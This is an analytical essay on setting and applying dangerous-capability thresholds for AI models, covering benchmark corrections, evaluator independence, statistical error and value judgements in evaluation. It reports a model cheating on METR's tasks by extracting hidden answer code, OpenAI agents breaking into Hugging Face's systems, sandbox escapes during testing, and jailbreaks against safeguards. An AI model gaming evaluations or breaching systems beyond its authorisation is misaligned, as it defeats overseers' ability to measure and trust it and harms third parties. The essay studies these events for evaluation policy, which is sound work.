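Auditors and embedded evaluators often use benchmarks that someone else built. The owner of a benchmark decides who may see the questions, when to correct them and when the test has become too easy to be useful. Funders can influence those decisions. Anyone who assigns grades to the scores comes close to setting a threshold, even if the grades have no legal force.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how these roles can overlap. The research organisation Epoch AI built and runs it, but OpenAI paid for most of the problems and has access to many of them. Epoch withholds some solutions from OpenAI so it can check whether OpenAI's models do just as well on problems the company couldn't have trained on. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, and later admitted it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the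 problems.

Epoch also corrects the benchmark. In June 2026, it published a new version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. FrontierMath doesn't measure a dangerous capability, so the correction mostly affected comparisons between models. If a regulator had set a cut score on FrontierMath, Epoch would have had to choose between leaving known errors in place and changing which models the regulator restricted.

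MLCommons, a consortium that includes AI companies and universities, goes a step further and grades its results. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, measures how often a chatbot gives answers that break a written safety standard. MLCommons publishes some practice prompts and keeps others secret for the official test. The grades compare a chatbot with a reference system based on smaller, widely accessible models:

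| Grade | Share of answers that break the standard |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference system's share |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's share |

Except for the top grade, these grades compare a chatbot with other models and don't depend on how much harm its answers could do. If the reference system breaks the standard in 2% of its answers, a chatbot that does so in 0.8% gets Very Good. If MLCommons later adopts a better reference system with a rate of 1%, the same chatbot drops to Good. MLCommons's members also include companies whose models it grades.

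MLCommons grades chatbots but doesn't decide who may release them. A hospital that buys only chatbots graded Very Good, or a regulator that bans those graded Poor, would turn a grade into a threshold. That threshold would depend on the reference system, which MLCommons didn't choose with either use in mind. The US school assessment avoids this problem by having an independent board set the achievement levels.

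### Carrying a cut score to a new version

When a test changes, someone has to work out which score on the new version means the same as the old cut score. Testing specialists call this equating, and examination boards do it regularly.

Suppose a test of a dangerous capability has 50 questions, and its owner removes 10 because their official answers are wrong. A model with 30 right answers scored 60% before the change. If none of those answers were on the removed questions, it now scores 75% (30 out of 40), although its ability is the same.

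If the cut score stays at 60%, a model needs only 24 right answers out of 40 to reach it. The same 24 right answers would have scored 48% on the old 50-question version. The correction has made the threshold much stricter, although nobody decided to tighten it. To keep the threshold where it was, the threshold setter has to raise the cut score to 75%.

Other faults have the opposite effect. Suppose the 10 questions gave away their answers, and every model got them right. Removing them leaves the model that had 30 right answers with 20 out of 40, or 50%. The 60% cut score that used to catch this model no longer does, so the equivalent cut score is 50%.

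When the owner replaces questions instead of only removing them, a common method is to run the same group of models on both versions. Linear equating then matches scores that are equally far from the group's average, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores vary):

new cut = m₂ + (s₂ / s₁) × (old cut − m₁)

Here m₁ and s₁ are the group's average and standard deviation on the old version, and m₂ and s₂ are the same measures on the new one. If the average rises from 50% to 62% and the standard deviation from 10 to 12 points, an old cut score of 60% becomes 62 + 1.2 × 10, or 74%.

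AI models are convenient for equating two versions of a test, because an evaluator can run a model on both without its remembering the first. But developers withdraw old models, and models from the same company tend to make similar mistakes, so a group of 20 may provide less information than 20 independent models would. Equating also requires both versions to measure the same ability. If the owner replaces a written biology test with a laboratory trial, no formula can convert the old cut score, and a new round of standard setting has to start from the performance standard. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace a metric as well as update its value, and anyone who follows that advice will eventually need a new round of standard setting.

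The benchmark's owner can do the calculation, since it doesn't require a view about acceptable risk. The threshold setter should approve the new cut score before anyone tests a new model, so that neither can choose the adjustment to suit a result. For this to work, the owner must also report every correction, including those that look purely technical.

### Access and money

The most practical objection to independent measurement is that the evaluators aren't very independent. Developers control access to their models and often pay the people who test them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

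SB 813 lets a verifier charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This prevents an explicit bargain over the result, but a verifier that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the company. If it earns $2 million a year from a client and expects to keep the work for another four years, a harsh report puts $8 million in future fees at risk, even though this year's fee is safe.

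A shared fund would weaken that incentive. Every developer would pay into it, and a public body would assign the evaluators, so a company couldn't punish a harsh report by hiring someone else. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. Nonprofits with their own funding could also serve as evaluators, and Anthropic is discussing trials with some. But few such groups exist, and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field still needs a viable business model.

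Publicly funded evaluators can still lack access. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't depend on OpenAI for funds, yet it couldn't properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. Evaluators can also lose informal access. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, and that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that all three violated its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them. A legal right to information, with protection for staff who provide it, would be more dependable than informal access.

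This objection applies much less to independent threshold setters. A panel doesn't need to see any company's model to decide how much extra risk of an epidemic is intolerable. To choose a cut score, it would need to know how a test works and what typical results look like, but it could learn much of that from older models. Even if developers keep doing most of the measuring for years, someone else could set the thresholds now.

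### Who answers for the verdict

Dividing the work can also make it unclear who is to blame, whereas a company that did everything itself could not blame a separate threshold setter or evaluator. If a model that passed every check helps someone cause a disaster, the threshold setter can blame the test, the evaluators can blame the threshold, and the developer can point out that it did what both asked.

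California's SB 813 leaves responsibility with the developer. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but not conclusive, so a favourable one isn't a complete defence. The developer also still decides whether to release the model. A similar arrangement would work if an independent panel set the threshold, provided everyone knew in advance who had the final say.

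Written records can make a failure easier to trace than it would be inside one organisation. Suppose a model scores 55%, the published cut score is 60%, and the model later proves dangerous. Investigators can rerun the test with better elicitation. If the model then scores 70%, the evaluators underestimated the model. If it still scores 55%, the cut score was too high or the test measured the wrong ability, and the panel's published reasons should help investigators tell which.

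Tasks assigned to nobody are harder to deal with. A California developer can publish a capability threshold such as "meaningful uplift" without defining it further. The Government Operations Agency has no duty to turn those words into a cut score, and two verifiers could reasonably choose different numbers. If a dispute reached court, a judge might have to decide, after the harm had happened, what the threshold had meant.

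## The case against relying on a fixed line

Having different people set thresholds and test models does little good if no test can show which side of a threshold a model is on. Critics of fixed thresholds think the evidence on dangerous capabilities is too uncertain for a decision to depend on one number, whoever sets it.

### Errors near the cut score

Suppose a test has 100 questions and a cut score of 60%. A model that could answer 65% of all questions of this kind should score above the cut, but about one time in eight it will get 59 or fewer right by chance, and the evaluators will clear it. With 400 questions, this happens less than 2% of the time. Both figures assume that the questions are independent. Real test questions are usually correlated, which makes the error larger.

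A threshold setter can allow for this with a safety margin, by putting the cut score below the level that actually matters. On the 100-question test, a margin would affect two models like this:

| Cut score | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 65% | Chance of restricting a model with a true rate of 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.5% | 18% |
| 55% | 1.5% | 54% |
| 50% | Less than 0.1% | 87% |

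A five-point margin prevents most missed dangers but triples false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm.

Real results can be closer than this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company treated that model as "High" in cybersecurity, a level that requires extra safeguards, but had not done so for GPT-5.2-Codex because the older model lacked consistency. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI associates with consistency, the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts, which chance could easily produce. The company also had other evidence, including a wider gap in simulated attacks on networks, where the newer model completed 12 of 15 scenarios and the older one 8.

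Adding questions reduces this kind of error, but it doesn't help if the testers fail to bring out what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. No ordinary safety margin would have covered that difference. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. For misuse, they accept that evaluators only need to be better than attackers at getting results from the model, though they doubt current evaluations meet even that standard.

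Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how imperfect tests delay the discovery that a model has crossed a threshold. They place danger on a single scale, and the evaluators report the highest level that their tests detect. Let y be the model's true level, y* the threshold, and r the sensitivity of the tests. If r is constant above the threshold, the chance that the evaluators notice the crossing is

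1 − e^(−r(y − y*))

The chance of detection is zero for a model exactly at the threshold. If r is 1, the chance rises to 63% when the model is one unit past the threshold and reaches 90% only at 2.3 units. If there are no tests for the levels just above the threshold, r is zero there, and nobody notices the crossing until the model has passed the gap. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend balancing tests near the current frontier with tests for more severe dangers. The formula shows why detection is delayed, but it can't be used to predict how long the delay will be, because real dangers don't fit on one scale and nobody knows r.

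### When every model passes

A rule-out score stops being useful once every new model exceeds it. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but they aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial is finished.

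OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026, when its Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI was also worried that Astra had seen the answers in training. OpenAI built a replacement from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. But each of the 20 flaws is worth five percentage points, so a cut score on the new test would be open to large errors.

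A cut score set on one test also doesn't carry over to its replacement. OpenAI updated its set of hacking challenges in 2025, and models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025).

### What developers did when they were unsure

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company hadn't shown to be sufficiently far below one. For Opus 4, the threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

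Two months later, OpenAI had to classify ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI counts a model as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but classified it as High as a precaution, reasoning that a series of seemingly minor improvements might carry a model over the threshold. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way the following month.

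For GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI used three cybersecurity tests with what it calls canary thresholds. It considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High classification, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might have interrupted an attack. The model passed all three, so OpenAI couldn't rule out that it was High. An outside company, Irregular, had also tested the model on more realistic attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them. If OpenAI had required proof that the model was High before acting, that result would have been a good reason not to act.

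By August, it was unclear whether Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical. In later tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI classified it as Critical on 1 September.

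| Date | Model and verdict | Release and access | Security and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4: need for ASL-3 not yet determined | Released with filters that block help with weapons | More than 100 controls against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data can leave |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent: High in biology, as a precaution | Released with monitoring of all use; a less restricted version planned for vetted researchers | Extra controls against theft of the version without safeguards |
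| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex: High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | Released to logged-in users; frequent users of risky functions had to verify their identity | Faster work on monitoring the company's own use |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra: Critical not ruled out | Not yet released | Internal work paused if it lacked stricter security; monitoring extended |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra: Critical | Release planned, with advanced cybersecurity work limited at first to a small group of testers | Safeguards judged sufficient for release; some small training runs still on hold |

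None of the first three verdicts kept a model off the market. The restrictions on Astra's development went further, and OpenAI imposed many of them while it was still unsure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold. The verdict doesn't explain all of the delay, because OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

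Treating a model as dangerous also creates false alarms for individual users. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor on deliberately difficult examples, it caught 88.8% of the risky responses, but only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were risky. Ordinary conversations would give different figures. To reduce the disruption for people who defend computer systems, OpenAI launched a programme that gives vetted users fuller access (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). The company expected Astra's safeguards to be even more intrusive. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they could stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

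Outsiders have had mixed reactions to these precautions. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT Agent as an example for other developers. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a reader asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had, and whether the distinction meant the company hadn't technically broken an earlier commitment.

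### Weighing more of the evidence

Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model may or may not have crossed a threshold. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other developers and governments to act. It found that it could apply safeguards to its own models despite the uncertainty, but that it had a weak case for asking everyone else to do the same.

The third version of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, relies more on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. These reports assess overall risk based on what the models can do, how people could misuse them, how the models could cause harm themselves, and how well the safeguards work. Although the new policy dropped the commitment to pause, it still recommends capability levels and matching safeguards for the whole industry. In April, Anthropic clarified its threshold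 for AI research after readers pointed out unclear wording.

Developers could keep the final threshold and add earlier warning levels that are easier to test. Nobody can ethically test whether a model enables a beginner to build and release a biological weapon. If the threshold describes the whole process, a developer can always point to one untested step and conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. A warning level could instead concern a single bottleneck. For example, a developer might commit to adding filters once beginners using the model finish a difficult laboratory procedure in half the usual time, and to restricting access once they need almost no correction from an expert. Developers can measure both with harmless substitutes, so partial evidence would lead to action instead of being dismissed as incomplete.

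Warning levels only work if the warning comes early enough. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways it could come too late. The warning sign and the dangerous ability may be so close together that a model reaches both between one round of tests and the next. Or a single improvement may produce both at once, in which case more frequent testing wouldn't help. OpenAI's canary thresholds are a partial example of warning levels. When GPT-5.3-Codex reached all of them, OpenAI concluded that the model might already be at the level they were meant to warn about.

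In a safety case, like the ones British nuclear operators write, the developer has to argue that a system is safe by breaking that claim into smaller ones and supporting each with evidence. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT Agent is structured somewhat like this. OpenAI claims that the safeguards prevent users from causing severe biological harm, that the company would detect any misuse that got through before it led to such harm, and that attackers are unlikely to steal the version without safeguards. A reviewer can question each claim separately, and the developer can rely on strong safeguards when it can't show that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

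Several safeguards together add less protection than they seem to if the same trick defeats them all. FAR.AI tested ChatGPT Agent's safeguards and warned that they relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It still found the system more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

Safety cases also have some of the problems they are meant to solve. Barnett and Thiergart point out that safety cases often assume a model can't do what it failed to do in a test. Someone must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a safety case can replace a capability threshold but still needs a risk threshold, written or not.

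### Judgement under pressure to release

Defenders of fixed thresholds reply that open-ended judgement is easiest to distort when a company has a finished model and wants to release it. Suppose a company estimates a risk by multiplying five quantities, such as the number of attackers and the chance that the filters fail, and each estimate is 20% too low. None looks unreasonable, but the result is only about a third of the true risk, because 0.8 to the fifth power is about 0.33. A company could do this without meaning to, and an outsider would have trouble proving it.

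Uncertainty also doesn't rule out a threshold, because the threshold can require action when danger is possible but unproven. If 60% is the level that matters on the 100-question test described earlier, evaluators can be 95% confident that a model's true rate is below that level if it scores 51 or lower, and above it if it scores 69 or higher. Scores from 52 to 68 don't support either conclusion with that much confidence. Models in that range would all go unrestricted under a rule that requires proof of danger, but would all be restricted under one that requires proof of safety.

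Demanding proof of safety also gives developers a reason to improve their tests. With 400 questions, a model can score almost 56% and still be ruled out as dangerous, so a developer with a harmless model benefits from a longer test. If the rule instead demands proof of danger, developers benefit from tests too weak to prove anything. Better statistics wouldn't correct for poor elicitation, so a rule that demands proof of safety would also have to specify how hard testers must try to elicit the capability.

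Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* worked roughly this way before its third version. A model could be released under the ordinary safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. OpenAI presented its decisions to act when it was unsure as voluntary precautions. A binding rule would make such precautions compulsory, including for developers who would rather wait for proof.

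If developers act on doubt, however, the threshold stops distinguishing between models once they pass all the quick tests, because developers can't rule out dangerous capabilities in any of them. The release decision then depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, and there is usually no cut score for that either. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, testers found six universal jailbreaks for one part of its safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that such jailbreaks would be hard to find, that its monitoring could still catch people who used them, and that it could fix them quickly.

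The wording of a threshold leaves room for judgement too. In the same document, OpenAI said it had recently realised that its framework might seem to require safeguards for any internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had meant to require them only if the model could also work on its own over long periods, and it did not yet have robust tests or thresholds for that ability.

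## Whether measurement can be kept free of judgements about risk

Proposals to take threshold setting away from AI evaluators are based on the assumption that an evaluator can report a result without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Philosophers of science have argued about this assumption since the 1950s. If it is wrong, evaluators who no longer set thresholds still make some decisions about risk, and outsiders are less likely to notice those decisions.

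### When the evidence is strong enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, a factory inspector should be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can be less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. It could therefore be right to accept the buckles and reject the drug on equally good evidence.

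Statisticians face this choice when they pick a significance level. At the common 5% level, a researcher who tests a useless treatment will wrongly report an effect one time in 20. Rudner quoted a textbook writer who admitted that the usual levels had become standard practice without strict theoretical justification.

Scientists could try to avoid judgements about risk by reporting how probable a hypothesis is and letting other people decide whether that is probable enough. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that they should do this because the same finding can have many uses. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs a higher probability than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict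 may be wrong for one of them. Applying the doctor's stricter standard to both would make the vet throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys.

AI test results also have several users. An evaluator who reports only that a model is "safe" applies the same standard whether the company plans to let anyone download the model or offer it only to vetted customers.

Rudner had anticipated this argument in 1953, replying that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection among the most serious against his own view. He also admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable, and he did not claim to have one.

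Rudner's reply seems right, but how much it matters depends on where the threshold is. If careful evaluators could reasonably put the probability of danger anywhere from 2% to 8%, the figure they pick determines the verdict for someone whose threshold is 5% but makes no difference to someone whose threshold is 20%.

### Judgements before the result

Jeffrey's proposal also works only if scientists can collect evidence without weighing the consequences of error. Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that they have to weigh these consequences when they choose a method, classify what they observe and interpret the results. Her examples come from research into whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer.

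In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of female rats given different doses of dioxin. Other pathologists later re-examined the same slides of liver tissue, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists in the 1990 evaluation had new standards meant to make classification clearer, but they still disagreed and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that evaluation.

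A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some real tumours and make dioxin look safer than it is, while one who calls them all cancerous will make it look more dangerous. A regulator who receives only the final count can't correct for either habit. Hiding which animals received the chemical can help, because a pathologist's habit may then affect the treated and untreated groups equally. In this study, though, the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists may have been able to tell which animals had received them.

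The size of the study mattered too. With 50 rats at each dose, researchers couldn't have detected one extra case of cancer per hundred rats, so a dose that seemed safe might still have caused cancer. The trial of AI models and laboratory beginners had a similar weakness, because so few people in either group finished the core tasks. Larger studies reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for one two-year study of 200 rats.

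Douglas argues that when the evidence allows two readings, and the wrong one would foreseeably hurt people, the scientist should take that harm into account. She doesn't think values count as evidence, so a pathologist who sees no tumour because a client would prefer none is still doing bad science.

American regulators had already tried to separate the two kinds of work. In 1983, the National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, recommended a clear distinction between risk assessment, which estimates how much harm something causes, and risk management, which decides what to do about it. The Council did not ask for a separate agency for each. It accepted that assessors have to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions that science can't fully settle, and wanted agencies to write guidelines for those assumptions in advance. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the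 Council added that officials and the people affected by a decision should help choose the questions an assessment tries to answer, and should keep talking to the analysts throughout. *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, Douglas's study of the dioxin research, concludes that nobody can claim risk assessment is free of values and that the regulatory process has to change to allow for this.

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that scientists can still keep values out by weakening a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. They can give an order of magnitude if the evidence doesn't support a precise range, or state a conclusion as a conditional if it depends on an uncertain assumption. A pathologist could report, for example, that a group of rats had ten tumours if borderline growths count and six if they don't. Betz's model for this practice is the Intergovernmental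 Panel on Climate Change, which guides its authors on how to express different kinds of uncertainty.

Betz's approach would have helped with the rat livers, but a decision-maker can do little with a claim so cautious that it fits every possibility. Someone has to decide how much caution to give up to get a useful answer. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that people who advise policymakers have to make value judgements for practical reasons. Suppose an adviser's evidence points to a probability between 3% and 12%, and the official form has one box for "below 5%" and another for "5% or more". Either box leaves out part of the range, so the adviser has to decide which omission would do less harm.

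### Three ways to score cheating

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored such attempts:

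| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a regulator had set a cut score of 50 hours. Under METR's standard rule, the model's whole confidence interval is below the cut score. Under either of the other rules, the best estimate is above it. Each interval allows for chance variation under one scoring rule but not for the choice of rule, so a regulator who saw only the first row would have been far too confident that the model was below the cut score.

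Each rule for scoring cheating depends on a different assumption about how the model would have done without it. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The 20% figure assumes that the model couldn't have solved any of the six honestly, and the 80% figure that it could have solved them all. The 50% figure assumes that it would have solved half of them, the same rate as on the other four. An evaluator could learn more by closing the loopholes and running the six tasks again, but this takes time and the model might find new ones.

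The best rule for scoring a stolen answer also depends on the danger the threshold is meant to address. If the concern is that a model could replace AI researchers, a stolen answer should count as a failure, because the model hasn't done the research. If the concern is hacking, extracting hidden code from a test is some evidence of the dangerous ability. An evaluator who doesn't know which danger the regulator has in mind has to guess which rule to use.

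METR had its standard rule before it tested the model, so it didn't choose the rule to suit the result. But it considered none of the three figures robust. It also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator may influence the estimate before scoring begins. METR could have followed Betz and reported only that the time horizon was probably between 5 and 11,400 hours. That range runs from an afternoon's work to more than five years of full-time work, and would have been little use to a regulator.

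METR went further and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but in reaching it METR accepted a hypothesis in Rudner's sense. Its summary gives no probability that the conclusion is wrong, so a reader who requires stronger evidence than METR did can't tell whether this evidence is enough.

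### Two ways to run the same test

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to a test and control what the model can see and remember. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning between moves and condensed long sessions so that Astra could reuse earlier work.

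ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives headline scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Those two runs also used different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is large at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
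| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scores below 80% on ARC-AGI-3 at all six settings with the Standard harness and above 80% at all six with the other. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a dangerous capability, but if a regulator had set a cut score of 80% on a dangerous-capability test with results like these, whoever chose the harness would have decided whether Astra reached it.

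ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. A threshold for misuse probably requires testing with the Provider Adapter, since a criminal with ordinary access to the model may have those features too. The regulator would then have to adjust any cut score it had set using older models' results with the Standard harness.

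Readers can easily lose track of which harness produced a score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure. News reports then compared it with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made this comparison without mentioning the difference in harnesses.

### How hard to look, and what to count

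OpenAI had found a similar problem in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the same games. At the time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a session passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing these two features raised the same model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI investigated because the low score surprised it, and an evaluator who expected a low score might not have done so.

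There is always another prompt, tool or round of training to try, so evaluators have to decide when to stop. Suppose another week of elicitation would cost $200,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a dangerous ability that they would otherwise miss. The week is worth paying for if missing that ability would cost more than $200 million. Evaluators who agree with those odds but stop anyway are implicitly judging that the loss would be smaller. Whoever sets the threshold could make this decision instead, for example by requiring evaluators to try as hard as a criminal group with a given budget would.

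Evaluators also decide how to turn a model's answers into a measure of ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every score depends on a theory of what it means to be capable, and that evaluators seldom state this theory. Most benchmarks report the average share of correct answers, which treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, which includes the Rasch model used by examination boards, accounts for how difficult each question is. Other methods estimate several separate skills.

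Jo and Wilson applied four such theories to the same answers from seven openly available models on eight sets of tasks. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one model that was equally accurate on two sets of tasks received a lower ability estimate for the set with easier questions. Of the two methods that estimate separate skills, the one that could attribute some wrong answers to poor knowledge of the world gave markedly higher scores for social reasoning. Jo and Wilson don't claim that any of the four theories is the correct one.

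The way a test combines scores from separate steps can change the verdict on a dangerous capability. In a four-step attack, a model might succeed 90% of the time on each of three steps and 30% of the time on the fourth, for an average of 75%. If the steps are independent and an attacker relies on the model for all four, the attack succeeds only about 22% of the time. If the attacker can always do the fourth step without the model, the attack succeeds about 73% of the time. Choosing between the last two figures requires a judgement about what attackers can already do, which the test does not measure.

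### What evaluators can leave to the threshold setter

A threshold setter can take back many of these decisions by making them before testing starts. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with the decision that the evaluation will inform. The designers then work out who might cause harm and which abilities those people would need, and set a threshold for each ability. The paper recommends that experts settle disagreements about the threshold at this stage, because disputes do more damage once the results are in. The setter could also choose the harness and the elicitation budget at this stage, and decide how to treat cheating. These instructions would serve much the same purpose as the guidelines that the National Research Council, in 1983, wanted regulators to write.

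METR found that even a rule chosen in advance can work badly. Evaluators should therefore also report the result under each of the other defensible rules. ARC Prize says it will publish results from both harnesses, clearly labelled. Jo and Wilson similarly recommend checking a conclusion against other plausible theories of capability and trying to explain any differences.

The setter then has to say in advance what happens when the rules give different results. With a cut score of 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would face restrictions if only one defensible estimate had to exceed it, but not if all of them did. Choosing between these policies means deciding whether a missed danger or a false alarm is worse, so the choice belongs to the setter.

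Evaluators would still have some discretion, because someone has to decide which rules are defensible. An evaluator could leave out a reasonable rule that gives an awkward result, or include so many rules that the range becomes useless. Full records of the tests would let outsiders check some of this by rescoring the cheating attempts under a different rule, without running the model again. Trying a different harness or more elicitation would require new tests, so it is especially important to agree on the harness and the amount of elicitation beforehand.

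Evaluators should also report their uncertainty instead of a single number. If every defensible estimate, with its margin of error, is on the same side of the threshold, which estimate the evaluators choose doesn't affect the verdict. If the estimates fall on both sides, the setter can pay for more testing or decide which error to risk.

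## Whether those who measure and decide move the line

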